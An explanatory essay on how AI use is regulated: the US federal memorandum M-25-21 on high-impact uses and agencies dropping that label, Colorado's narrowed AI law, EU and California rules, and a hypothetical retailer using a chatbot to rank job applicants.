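In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how federal agencies should use AI. Under it, a use is *high-impact* if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies have to test the tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies.

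Each agency decides which of its uses meet the definition. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses in the agencies' inventories, more than double its 2024 figure of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found growth of only 69% because it used a higher 2024 total of about 2,100. Neither count includes the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

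Agencies labelled 445 (12.3%) of the 2025 uses high-impact. In 2024, under the Biden administration's broader definition, they had put 16.5% in the equivalent categories. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those with a high-risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, including systems for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

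The agencies ruled that a further 110 uses weren't high-impact, although they were of a kind presumed to be, which is about one for every four uses that did get the label. Some of these rulings may well be right. NASA, for example, told FedScoop that it had assessed three possible cases thoroughly before deciding against the label. But several agencies removed labels around the time of the April deadline, when keeping a label meant either meeting the requirements or switching the tool off.

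The definition makes this easy because an AI system usually informs an official who makes the final decision, so an agency can nearly always argue that the official's judgment was the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover more trivial uses, but it would give agencies less room to choose the answer that suits them.

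Labeling a use high-impact doesn't guarantee the safeguards either. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required risk-management information. This figure isn't the share of unsafe tools, because an agency may have done a test and failed to report it, but outsiders will find it hard to tell an unreported test from one that was never done. In FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute complains that the Justice Department's entries make it extremely difficult to judge how good its tools are or who is checking them.

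### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that never took effect. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. President Trump singled out the law in a December 2025 order against state AI laws (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May.

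The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers AI that "materially influences" a *consequential decision* about someone's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The influence must be more than trivial and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Companies using such AI must tell people about it, explain unfavourable decisions and offer a human review.

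In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date. Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by that date.

### One chatbot, two jobs

Imagine a shoe retailer with shops in Dublin and Denver. It receives 200 applications for a manager's job, has a general chatbot rank them, and gives the top 20 to a recruiter to read. The same afternoon, the chatbot writes an advertisement for winter boots. Once all the rules apply, the duties will look roughly like this:

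| | Ranking applicants | Advertising boots |
|---|---|---|
| EU: the chatbot's maker | Duties for general-purpose models, plus a provider's high-risk duties if it offers the chatbot for hiring | Duties for general-purpose models, and a mark on AI-generated content |
| EU: the retailer | Human oversight, logs and notice to applicants, plus a provider's duties if it changed the chatbot's purpose | A label if the advertisement contains a deepfake |
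| Colorado: the chatbot's maker | Documentation, if it markets or configures the chatbot for such decisions | None |
| Colorado: the retailer | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review and records | None |
| M-25-21: a federal agency doing the same | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals, if the ranking is a principal basis for the decision | An entry on a form for common commercial tools |

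The right-hand column shows the attraction of judging by use, which is that some uses require little paperwork. A retailer doesn't need an impact assessment to sell boots with AI. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) covers its staff's use of Microsoft's Copilot for first drafts in a single row of a table.

The left-hand column is harder to apply. In Dublin, the retailer can't use the Article 6(3) exemption, because ranking applicants means profiling them. It is less clear when the retailer becomes a provider. Building a screening program on top of the model would surely count as changing its purpose, but a manager who pastes 200 CVs into a chat window may only be using it. Neither case carries high-risk duties until December 2027, although European data protection and discrimination laws already apply.

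If one company made both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the retailer.

In Denver, the retailer would have to tell all the applicants that it uses the chatbot. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the decision and the chatbot's part in it. Applicants could correct wrong information and ask a person to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado exempts general chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, if the terms of use forbid such decisions. The retailer probably doesn't qualify for that exemption because it intends to use the chatbot for hiring, but the maker can still avoid most duties by not selling the chatbot for that purpose.

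### Where the lines fall

The boundary is less clear than the boots example suggests. Suppose the chatbot instead writes an advertisement for the manager's job, and the retailer then uses AI to choose who sees it. Annex III includes AI that targets job advertisements, so in Dublin choosing the audience is high-risk, but writing the text isn't. Colorado leaves all advertising out of its definition of a consequential decision, even though a woman who never sees the advertisement is no more likely to get the job than the applicant ranked 150th.

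Legislators also disagree about how much AI must contribute to a decision before a law applies. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's law, apply only when a business uses the output without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The retailer's recruiter may do all of this for the top 20 applicants, but nobody does it for the other 180, so the rules probably cover the use of the ranking to eliminate them.

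Under M-25-21, officials could disagree about whether the ranking or the recruiter's choice was the principal basis for those 180 rejections. Colorado's test is easier to meet, and businesses have fought over its details. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state should narrow a proposed presumption about when AI materially influences a decision. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations want stronger rules.

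The label "hiring" is therefore too vague for a regulator. A use-case entry also needs to state which decision depends on the output and what a person does between the output and the decision.

### Laws aimed at the developer

Other laws apply regardless of how the AI is used. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state. The maker of the retailer's chatbot would have the same duties whether its customers used it to rank applicants or to sell boots.

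This approach has practical advantages. It covers only a handful of companies, which a regulator can identify before anyone has used the model, and a developer cannot avoid the law by renaming a use. A single rule can also cover an ability like Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, which would help attackers in any sector. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can give a smaller model the same abilities. SB 53 also does nothing for the 180 applicants, because it covers catastrophic risks, not unfair rejections.

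The case for regulating uses is strongest when a retailer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants. The retailer knows what the job requires, how it uses the ranking and whom it has turned down, while the chatbot's maker knows none of this. Regulating uses also lets legal duties match the stakes, so a shopkeeper can use a chatbot to write advertisements without hiring a lawyer.

Combining rules for uses with rules for models costs more and can leave a small firm dealing with several regulators. It is still the better choice, because each kind of rule covers harms that the other misses, and the people who control a use depend on information from the developer. A retailer can't properly oversee a ranking unless it knows where the model tends to go wrong. The EU's experience supports this, since its legislators started with uses and found that they needed rules for models too. Even together, the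 two kinds of rule miss much of the system-wide harm, such as translators' loss of work.

### Who would enforce the rules

Neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's law has yet applied to a hiring decision, so there is no evidence on whether they protect applicants. Colorado's preparations for enforcement are modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing action, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

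A rejected applicant can't sue under the new law, though existing discrimination law still applies. To use either law, the applicant ranked 150th would first have to find out that a chatbot did the ranking. The retailer is supposed to tell her, but it has the most to lose from doing so.
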